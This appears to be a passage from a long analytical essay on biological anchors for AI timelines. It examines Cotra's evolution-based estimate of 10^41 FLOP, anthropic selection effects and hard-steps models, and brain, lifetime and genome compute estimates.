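Evolving populations were probably much larger than a search needs. Cotra points out that their size depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, not on saving computation. Suppose that a useful mutation turns up once in 10^9 births. Among 10^21 worms it turns up 10^12 times in every generation, and a population of 10^9 would still find it about once a generation with a trillionth of the computation. But a mutation that turns up once in 10^20 births takes about 10^20 births to find, whatever the population size. The saving therefore depends on how rare the important mutations were. Experiments can also test the effect of population size. Mazloumi, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2025) built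 a simulator for much larger populations than earlier work had used, to study how population and physical scale shape the behaviours that evolve.

Luck slowed evolution further. If one kind of animal survives 51% of the time and another 50%, it takes about 20,000 animals of each kind to detect the difference reliably. A test without luck would need only one of each, which is four orders of magnitude fewer animals.

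Evolution also keeps producing mutations that are always lethal, but these add little to Cotra's figure, because an embryo that dies before it has a nervous system does no neural computation. Evolution wastes more by not exploiting the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects. Gradient descent does the most to correct this. It can save up to nine orders of magnitude of compute on a network with a billion parameters, though only in adjusting the parameters, not in choosing the design.

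Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers would notice this and allow larger changes for a while or set a smoother series of tests. How much compute this would save depends on how long evolution was stuck, which nobody knows.

Finally, nearly everything an animal learns is lost to evolution when the animal dies. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls it a crippling flaw that each learner is deleted soon after it starts. He argues that the best way known to turn computation into ability is to tune the training process on small models and then train one big model, instead of splitting the budget among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs. This is good advice for anyone who already has a design that improves with size, but it is less help in finding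 one.

These savings overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. For example, evolution averages out luck partly through large populations, so a search whose tests depended less on luck could use fewer animals.

### How much a search would have to save

Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, for all anyone knows, the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. These would reduce Cotra's 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 and 10^16. The last is hard to believe because, by Cotra's figures, a human brain performs 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds. Shulman and Bostrom's own starting range went much higher, including 4 × 10^51 FLOP for their most detailed neuron model. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce that to 4 × 10^26, and switching to their neuron model that needs the least compute would account for ten of the 25.

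A frontier training run uses roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, so a search estimated at 10^41 FLOP would need 14 or 15 orders of magnitude less compute to fit within one. It would need 19 orders of magnitude less to run on one GPU for a year. The last column of the table gives the number of candidates each budget could test if every test lasted as long as a human childhood and used 10^24 FLOP.

| Budget | FLOP | Orders of magnitude to save | Full childhoods it pays for |
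|---|---|---|---|
| Run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | 10^27 | 14 | 1,000 |
| Smaller frontier run | 10^26 | 15 | 100 |
| GPT-3's final run | 3 × 10^23 | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| One GPU for a year | 10^22 | 19 | 0.01 |

If a search's compute budget is more than 17 orders of magnitude smaller than evolution's, it can't cover the computation a human brain does in one childhood. A better search can't fix that by itself, because it still has to test at least one candidate. A small-scale search therefore needs either short tests that still pick out the right design, or a design that learns with much less computation than a brain. Tests can be very short, since one GPU-year would cover 10^12 worm lifetimes, but it is unclear whether such tests can reveal anything about general intelligence.

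### AlphaStar and one second of evolution

Cotra compared the computation used to train AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, with less than one second of evolutionary history. If evolution is assumed to run at 10^25 FLOP/s, any training run below 10^25 FLOP amounts to less than one second of it.

A second is about a millionth of a worm's life and leaves no time for selection, so comparing AlphaStar with what 10^21 worms could evolve in one second can't show that engineers are vastly more efficient than evolution. A fairer comparison would use the same 10^25 FLOP to follow 10^9 worms for a million generations, which is long enough for animals to change a great deal. The gap between AlphaStar and what those worms might become is much harder to judge.

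AlphaStar also had human help, and it learned only one game. DeepMind's researchers designed its network and started its training on records of human games, so part of its skill came from brains that evolution had already produced.

The comparison is more useful for showing particular ways to save compute. Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), in *AlphaStar*, analyse the AlphaStar system as a form of evolutionary search. Its evolution is Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit what their parents learned, and its agents improve by competing against one another. Natural selection also involves competition, but it cannot pass on a trained brain. AlphaStar shows that engineers can remove this limitation, but not how many orders of magnitude of compute doing so would save in a search for general intelligence.

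### Starting partway

Engineers can choose where to start the search and need not begin with the first nervous systems. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) compares four starting points. The simulation could begin with an artificial chemistry, from which even self-copying has to emerge. It could begin with things that already copy themselves, and let their methods of reproduction evolve. It could keep those methods fixed, as ordinary evolutionary algorithms do, or it could skip evolution and begin with a learning system that people designed. Each successive option needs less computation but builds in more assumptions, and a wrong assumption can exclude the designs the search is meant to find.

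Hannun favours starting with something like the first large multicellular organisms and letting the methods of reproduction evolve. Those organisms were still fairly simple, and by then most of the time it took to reach human intelligence had already passed. He acknowledges that his curve of complexity over time rests on his own judgement. Starting there doesn't reduce Cotra's figure, which already begins only when nervous systems appear.

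Starting the count later reduces the total only a little if it still includes every animal, because the number of worms hardly changes over time. Shulman and Bostrom say the last common ancestor of humans and elephants lived about 100 million years ago. Starting there instead of 600 million years ago cuts the total by a factor of six. Ege Erdil, whose argument Ahuja and Schmidt describe, thinks all the abilities that matter for general intelligence developed in the last 10 million years. Starting then cuts the total by a factor of sixty.

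The search saves more compute if it also leaves out the worms and simulates only animals like the one it starts with. The table assumes 10^19 insects at 10^5 FLOP/s each, 10^11 small mammals at 10^12 FLOP/s each, and 10^7 apes at 10^15 FLOP/s each. The figures for small mammals and apes are rough guesses.

| Starting point | Million years to go | FLOP, all animals | FLOP, similar animals only |
|---|---|---|---|
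| First nerve nets | 600 | 10^41 | 10^41 |
| Insect | 400 | 7 × 10^40 | 10^40 |
| Small mammal | 100 | 2 × 10^40 | 3 × 10^38 |
| Ape | 10 | 2 × 10^39 | 3 × 10^36 |

Even starting the search from an ape's brain would reduce the compute needed by only four or five orders of magnitude, and the search would still need nine or ten orders of magnitude more than a run the size of Astra's. Starting there also requires a working program with the abilities of an ape's brain, and anyone who had one would probably have solved much of the problem already.

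### Is 10^41 an upper bound?

Ahuja and Schmidt call the figure a soft upper bound because they think human designs and methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection. Karnofsky uses it similarly in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He doesn't expect anyone to build AI by rerunning evolution. But Cotra projects that this much computation will be affordable by 2100, which is partly why he would be significantly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He puts the chance of its arriving by that date at about two in three.

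Cotra centres one of her several hypotheses on 10^41 and gives that hypothesis a weight of 10%. She disagrees with researchers who think AI needs substantially more computation than all animal brains performed, but says the hypothesis should assign substantial probability to their being right. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Marius Hobbhahn would cut the hypothesis's weight to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient.

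Lin questions any bound of this kind because nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that is sure to include something like the brain. Brains have complicated feedback connections and change their structure during life. A search that leaves out designs with these features could use 10^41 FLOP and find nothing, while one that includes every conceivable design could need far more.

Ahuja and Schmidt settle part of the dispute by distinguishing the compute evolution actually used from the compute people would need for an evolution-like search with modern tools. The 10^41 estimate is too low for a literal rerun of evolution because it leaves out simulating the world. It is probably far too high for an engineered search, provided the engineers know roughly which designs to search. Under that condition, it is best read as a loose upper bound, not a central estimate. Corrections can't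 make it precise, because when Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the smallest world and population that would do, they found they were no longer counting what evolution did, only guessing what might be enough.

This matters more to people who relied more heavily on the figure. The commenter who made the graphics card calculation treated the figure as a loose bound and said raising it by six orders of magnitude would hardly change his forecast. Sempere had found the figure one of the more persuasive arguments for AGI this century, because he believed repeating evolution in full would probably work. Even so, he thought his objection should change most people's views by between 0.1% and 10%.

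## Was evolution lucky on Earth?

The figure of 10^41 FLOP covers the animals of one planet, Earth, where intelligence did evolve. If intelligence evolves on most planets with animal life, that much evolution is usually enough. If it evolves on only one in a billion, engineers repeating evolution would have to run the whole process about a billion times, for a total of 10^50 FLOP.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't tell us whether evolution was lucky here. Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however many other planets never produced it, because those planets have nobody to notice its absence. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

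Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme cases. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, which evolve on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so human-level brains evolve on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. Repeating evolution until it produced such brains would then take about 10^1041 FLOP. In a large enough universe, both cases produce observers, who would all find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet.

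The bias affects only traits that observers need in order to exist. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar, which we could exist without. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect not to find any, so finding it is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve.

### Reasoning from your own existence

How much we can learn from our own existence depends on how we resolve a dispute in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people and learn that your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

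Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, meaning the group you count yourself as belonging to. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. So

P(heads) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101

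Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. The low room number then favours heads by a hundred to one, which makes heads and tails equally likely.

| | P(heads) before seeing the number | P(heads) after seeing it |
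|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA and SIA together | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The same reasoning applies with planets in place of rooms. If the reference class under SSA is evolved intelligent beings, every member lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether such planets are common or rare. Our existence therefore doesn't help us choose between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence.

SIA, by contrast, strongly favors Non-hard Intelligence. If Non-hard Intelligence is true, there are about 10^1000 times as many observers like us, so SIA multiplies its odds by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that hardly any evidence could overcome this. Even if biological evidence showed that Hard Intelligence was 10^24 times as likely, the odds would still be 10^976 to one against it.

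SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, though. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few observers would live, like us, on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no sign of aliens. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not vastly rarer. Anyone who accepts SIA can therefore keep the evolution anchor with a modest correction.

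Many people find this too easy, because the conclusion hardly depends on biology. SIA also leads to strange conclusions elsewhere, such as that someone who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the general difficulty, known as the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, that someone using SIA will strongly prefer whichever theory predicts the most observers like us.

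SSA also has a problem, because its answers can depend on the reference class. If yours includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, your room number is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Brewer and colleagues try to avoid this by combining two probabilities: that someone with exactly your memories exists, and that a random draw from all observers would pick that person. They argue that the choice of reference class then makes no real difference, as long as the class is large enough. Their formula gives a probability of 100/101 for heads in the coin toss. It gives no evidence either way in the case of the planets, because a universe with more civilisations makes you more likely to exist but less likely to be the one picked.

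Another objection is that we should judge old evidence as it would have looked beforehand. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarises Whitmire's version of this argument, which concerns the origin of life. Before life began, its appearance on Earth was much more likely if life starts easily, so Whitmire takes its existence as evidence that it does. This reasoning would suit a planet chosen in advance and then checked for life, but we are asking about Earth only because life appeared here. The dispute is unsettled, so it is worth asking what we can infer from the biological evidence under SSA, which is less favourable to the evolution anchor.

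### Clever animals that are not our ancestors

SSA leads us to expect one line of descent that ends in intelligent observers, but it gives no reason to expect clever animals on other branches of the tree of life. Convergent evolution, in which lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve that the selection effect doesn't undermine.

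The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large brains, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago, long before the one we share with elephants. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty who bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube.

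If evolving a tool-using brain from a worm took one-in-a-million luck, we should still expect to find that it happened in our own ancestors, but the chance that it also happened in octopuses would be about one in a million. Octopuses do use tools, which is good evidence that evolution on Earth didn't need enormous luck to get from the first nervous systems to something like a crow.

However, all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Nervous systems may have evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to produce. The ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous feature that made its nervous system easy to extend. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

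The evidence also covers only intelligence below the human level. A crow's brain might work in a way that doesn't scale up, just as chess programs beat people at chess but can do little else. No other living species has human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the step from animal to human intelligence was hard, because the first species to make it may stop others from doing so. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

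### Timing and hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligence took over four billion years to evolve, which is close to the whole period for which Earth can support complex life. Different processes drive evolution and the ageing of stars, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to match. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that on the few planets where it evolves in time, it tends to evolve late.

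In the model he built on this idea, intelligence requires several hard steps in a fixed order. A step is hard if the average wait for it is longer than the planet's habitable period. Take a habitable period of 5.5 billion years and two hard steps, one with an average wait of 100 billion years and the other of 10,000 billion. The chance that both happen in time and in order is about

5.5² ÷ (2 × 100 × 10,000) ≈ 1.5 × 10^-5

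or one planet in 66,000. On those lucky planets, each step was about equally likely to happen at any moment, so the two dates are like two random points in the period. On average they fall a third and two thirds of the way through, after 1.8 and 3.7 billion years. The second step took no longer than the first, although it was a hundred times harder. If it were a million times harder again, successful planets would be a million times rarer and their histories would look the same.

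If evolution completes n hard steps within a planet's habitable period, the last one falls on average n/(n+1) of the way through, as Carter set out in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, a fifth of the total, which is the average time remaining after four steps. The chance of completing all n steps at least as early as we did is 0.8^n.

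| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance of having at least 1.1 billion left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 × 10^-10 |

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps. This rules out the idea that evolution was lucky hundreds of times in a row, but it puts no limit on how lucky any single step was.

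The change from ape to human took only about six million years, but this doesn't rule out a hard step. Observers appear just after the last hard step, whatever it was, so that step could have occurred during the change. Two hard steps in that time are unlikely, however. If there were five hard steps and the last has only just happened, the chance that another fell within the previous six million years is about 0.5%. The same calculation gives 44% for the 600 million years since the first nervous systems, so convergent evolution is better evidence than timing about brains before humans.

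In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how lucky evolution was on Earth. They assumed that the average wait for each transition could be anything from 10^-14 to 10^10 billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely, and then updated on the fossil dates. For a model with three transitions (the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence), they reported a probability of over 90% that the chance of all three happening on a planet like Earth is below 1 in 10^12.

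That figure looks too strong. With two transitions, even the longest waits the paper allows give a chance of about 1 in 10^19, yet its table assigns about a third of the probability to chances below 1 in 10^24. The paper's starting probabilities closely fit its stated assumptions if the thresholds are powers of e (about 2.7) instead of powers of ten. If that is the explanation, "1 in 10^12" should be roughly 1 in 160,000.

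The result also depends heavily on the assumed range of waits. Even before the fossil dates were included, the three-transition model put about half the probability below the same threshold. Fossils can show that very short waits are unlikely, but they can't distinguish a long wait from an extremely long one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that adopting SIA would greatly undermine their conclusion.

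### Were there any hard steps?

Mills and colleagues question the coincidence that started the argument. Carter could think of no reason why intelligence would have been greatly delayed if it was easy to evolve, but a lack of oxygen could have delayed it. People need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much only for roughly the last 400 million years, about 9% of Earth's history. Evolution may have moved fairly quickly whenever conditions allowed.

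They also doubt that a step was improbable just because it seems to have happened once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, or the first to succeed may have kept others from doing so. For example, biologists long thought that the light-harvesting parts of plant and algal cells came from a single merger with a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had acquired its own version from different bacteria only 90–140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed.

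Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and an explanation based on oxygen may not be enough to replace it. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added late oxygen to their model, quick transitions became more likely, but it still assigned most of the probability to very low chances of success. However, Carter's argument relied on the timing having no good alternative explanation, and Mills and colleagues have now provided one.

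Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend the idea of rare steps but name only two, the genetic code and symbolic language. Each step required both a code and something to interpret it, and these two parts are of little use without each other. A cell's genes, for instance, describe the molecules that read them. Both parts had to become established together, and Prokopenko and colleagues think evolution has few ways to achieve this and can easily fail. They present this as a conjecture and don't estimate the odds.

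### How much luck adds to the computation

If intelligence evolves on a fraction p of planets, repeating evolution until it succeeds multiplies the total compute by 1/p. A chance of 1 in 160,000 would raise an estimate of 10^41 FLOP to about 10^46, and 1 in 10^12 would raise it to 10^53. But these chances include several kinds of luck that an engineer doesn't have to reproduce.

Luck with the planet can mostly be left out, because a simulation doesn't need a stable star, a suitable orbit or an atmosphere that slowly fills with oxygen. It doesn't need to wait for an asteroid either. If mammals and birds could evolve large brains only after an impact killed off the dinosaurs, then crows and elephants share that luck with us, and convergent evolution can't reveal it. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests that disasters can help more generally, and engineers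 can wipe out a simulated population whenever they like.

Luck in early biology also matters little to the compute estimate. The origin of life, the genetic code, complex cells and sex all came before the first nervous systems, where Cotra's count begins, and engineers can skip them. Most of the transitions that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues studied are among these early steps. If those steps were the hard ones, using the study's odds to correct the estimate for luck would make the correction far too large.

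The evolutionary steps where luck could matter are the neuron, an early brain layout that happened to be easy to extend, and the transition from clever animals to people. According to Shulman and Bostrom, existing computer models of single neurons predict their behaviour well but could still be missing something important. The last step may have depended on the lucky development of language, but that would matter only to a search that used no human text.

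Engineers can also save a simulation after a lucky step and continue from there. Suppose that two lucky steps remain and each happens on one planet in a million. Without saving, it would take about 10^12 planets for both to happen on the same one. Engineers could instead run about a million simulated planets until the first step happened on one, copy that planet a million times, and wait for the second. That takes about two million runs, so the extra compute falls from twelve orders of magnitude to about six. This works only if engineers recognise the first step when it happens, and a brain layout whose only advantage is being easy to extend might look no different from its rivals for millions of generations.

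Running one simulated planet for longer can help in a similar way, because the chance of completing n hard steps grows at first as the nth power of the time available. If there are ten equally hard steps and the original run has a 1 in 10^20 chance of completing them all, a run about 200 times as long would have an even chance and use about 2 × 10^43 FLOP in total. If all the luck lay in a single step, a longer run would not reduce the compute needed, and the total would be about 10^61 FLOP.

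Under SSA, then, the evidence sets no firm limit on how much luck could add to the compute estimate. If engineers start with adequate models of neurons, I expect only a few extra orders of magnitude up to the level of a crow, but going from there to human intelligence could add many more. This makes 10^41 FLOP a less secure upper bound on the compute needed to repeat evolution. It matters less for other ways of finding intelligence, since people can design things that are very hard for evolution to produce. Shulman's examples are fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission.

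## What do estimates from the brain, a lifetime and the genome give?

The evolution anchor includes the whole search that produced the brain's design. Cotra's other estimates assume that researchers can skip some or all of that search, and their medians range from 10^27 to 10^38 FLOP. All of them start from how fast a human brain computes, which nobody can measure directly.

### From the retina to the brain

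In the early 1970s John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were needed. Those computers ran at about 10^6 operations per second. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he was McCarthy's student and disagreed, because the machines were too slow even for simple vision. He counted switching operations in the brain and estimated roughly 10^12 operations per second.

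In the mid-1980s he tried again with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did part of its job. A later chapter, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the calculation. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or movement in one patch of the image, and updates them about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect each edge or movement.

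10^6 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec first scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he switched to volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10^14. The neuron counts in the 1998 chapter, 10^8 for the retina and 10^11 for the brain, would give 10^12, so scaling by volume instead of neuron count can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

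A rate of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each neuron. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a thousand neurons do together without copying each one.

### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), asked what rate of computation would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. That rate may be higher than the minimum needed. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he compares estimating it to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better builder might need far fewer.

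The method Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between neurons. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, called a spike, to its synapses. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. A simple model of what one spike does to the next neuron takes about one FLOP, but he allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated.

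10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Each neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or stay silent. Allowing 100 to 10^6 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons gives the same range. Carlsmith expects the compute for learning to fall within this range too, though he is less sure. The brain's other chemical and electrical signals probably add little, because most of them are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes.

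He uses his other methods mainly as checks. He thinks Moravec's retina estimate leaves out too much, since a retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives a far higher figure, but these networks may use much more computation than the task requires.

Image classifiers provide another way to estimate the brain's compute. One efficient network used about 10^10 FLOP/s to recognise ten images a second. If matching human eyesight would take a hundred times more, and a person uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain for the task, the whole brain would come to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his inputs here "very made-up".

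AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* starts from how fast signals move between neurons, using a measure of how quickly a computer can follow the links in a network. It estimates that the brain follows about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each link they follow, and applying that ratio to the brain gives the range in the table.

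| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Moravec's retina figure, with Carlsmith's range of scaling factors | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Spikes and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Image classifiers | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication between neurons | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Landauer limit on the brain's 20 watts | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21, depending on the type of arithmetic |

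Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and sees an under 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He talked to more than 30 experts but warns that those willing to take part may have favoured lower figures.

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15, the middle of Carlsmith's main range on a logarithmic scale. She uses 10^16 for an artificial model because she assumes human designs are somewhat less efficient than the brain.

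On these figures, a single H100, rated at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, is now fast enough to run a brain-like program. Memory is a bigger obstacle. At Moravec's one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses need 100 terabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of a thousand H100s. The program would also have to be trained, which can take far more compute than a single run. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses 10^10 FLOP per image and took 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

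### One childhood

The lifetime anchor, 10^24 FLOP, is the brain's computing rate multiplied by 10^9 seconds of growing up. Across Carlsmith's main range for that rate, the anchor runs from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, or 1 to 10,000 GPU-years.

Cotra doesn't expect engineers to match childhood so closely. She moves the median up by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27, for four reasons:

- Existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. Counting 32 years as a lifetime, GPT-3 read for the equivalent of 100 lifetimes, while OpenAI Five, which plays the strategy game Dota 2, played for 200 and AlphaStar for 10,000.
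- A bigger model also needs more data. If the model uses ten times as much computation per second as a brain, its training takes about a hundred times as much.
- A comparison of human technology with natural counterparts, by the researcher Paul Christiano, found that machines tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Growing up seems more like being made than like running.
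- Babies may be born with a head start, such as a feel for faces, language and the way objects move. Researchers would have to find a way to build this in, or let the model learn it.

The reasons overlap, since models may need more data because they lack a baby's head start. Cotra says she chose three orders of magnitude "somewhat arbitrarily", and her distribution has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. When she then lowered the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford, the median rose to 10^28.

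### A network as large as a brain

The neural network anchors ask what it would take to train an ordinary network that runs at about the brain's rate. Cotra extrapolates from how training costs grew in existing networks:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time in which it takes in as much as a person does in one second. For text, that amount is three or four words, as Epoch AI explains. A model that computes and reads a thousand times faster than a brain therefore has the same F as the brain. H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points needed. In a worked example, Cotra sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8.

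She uses 10^16 for F. To find P, she notes that typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and that a model working at human speed would run somewhere between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. That comes to between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so the model would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centres her estimate on 3 × 10^14, roughly one parameter per synapse. Such a model needs 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the cost is

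10^16 × 32 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

Cotra's own median for short horizons is 10^31. She combines whole probability distributions instead of multiplying their central values, which may explain the difference.

| Horizon | Range | Central value | Multiplying central values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
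| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

Epoch AI's summary gives 10^32 for short horizons and 10^37 for long ones, so these medians are reliable to about one order of magnitude at best.

An error in the brain's rate, F, matters more here than in the lifetime anchor. If F is ten times larger, so is P, and with α at 0.8 the total training compute grows by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63. Carlsmith's main range for F spans four orders of magnitude, so the estimate of training compute spans about seven, which is as wide as the gap between Cotra's short and long horizons.

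Under the same formula, the lifetime anchor is right only if a model much smaller than the human brain can do human work, or if a brain-sized model can learn from far less data than the trend predicts. Cotra thinks both are unlikely. As an example of the first, a model with 10^12 parameters, running at 10^12 FLOP per subjective second with a ten-second horizon, would take about 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By Cotra's figures, this model is about as powerful as a mouse brain, so it would have to do human work with a thousandth of a human brain's computation.

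### Why the horizon could be seconds or years

Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and considers anything from one subjective second to several years plausible. The argument for a short horizon is that many long tasks are made of short ones. In Karnofsky's example, a model that has had a million tries at writing a good next sentence may be able to write an entire essay one sentence at a time, without needing a million tries at whole essays.

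The argument for a long horizon starts from how quickly people learn. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra thinks a transformative model must pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, and she doubts that researchers can write a learning algorithm that good by hand. Gradient descent would instead have to find a model that contains a better learning method of its own, which is called meta-learning. Comparing how well two models learn requires giving both of them time to learn something. When natural selection shaped this ability in animals, as it probably did, each comparison took a generation, usually months or years.

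Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model would cost roughly a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices if each try took days, weeks or months. That is far more than all the wealth in the world.

There are several ways to shorten the wait for feedback. A person can judge a step by whether it is likely to help later, as when parents praise a child for brushing her teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long chains, or learn a rule on small problems that still works on large ones, as with arithmetic. Skills whose results take a long time to appear may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

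Most real tasks mix short and long horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mix. If just 1% of the data needs a one-year horizon, the average is at least 3.7 days. Cotra also tried a model with ten horizons, from one second to 10^9 seconds, each ten times longer than the last. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes with a share of 80% and 4.4 years with a share of 20%, which is about 150,000 times longer. Nobody knows the right share, and this choice alone changes the estimated training compute by five orders of magnitude.

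*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concluded that researchers can't use horizon length to predict training compute in practice. Horizon length is difficult to measure accurately, and the formula doesn't account for the compute saved by techniques such as starting with easy tasks and moving on to harder ones. The evidence was weak, as the post says, but it gives no reason to narrow Cotra's range.

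### As many parameters as the genome has bytes

Human DNA has about 3 × 10^9 letters. Each letter is one of four, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. This is far too little to specify every connection in the brain. Moravec observed that an insect's genome is large enough to specify the links of each of its hundred thousand neurons, whereas the human genome has only a few billion bits for 10^11 neurons, less than a tenth of a bit per neuron. Most of the human brain therefore seems to consist of regular structures that experience refines.

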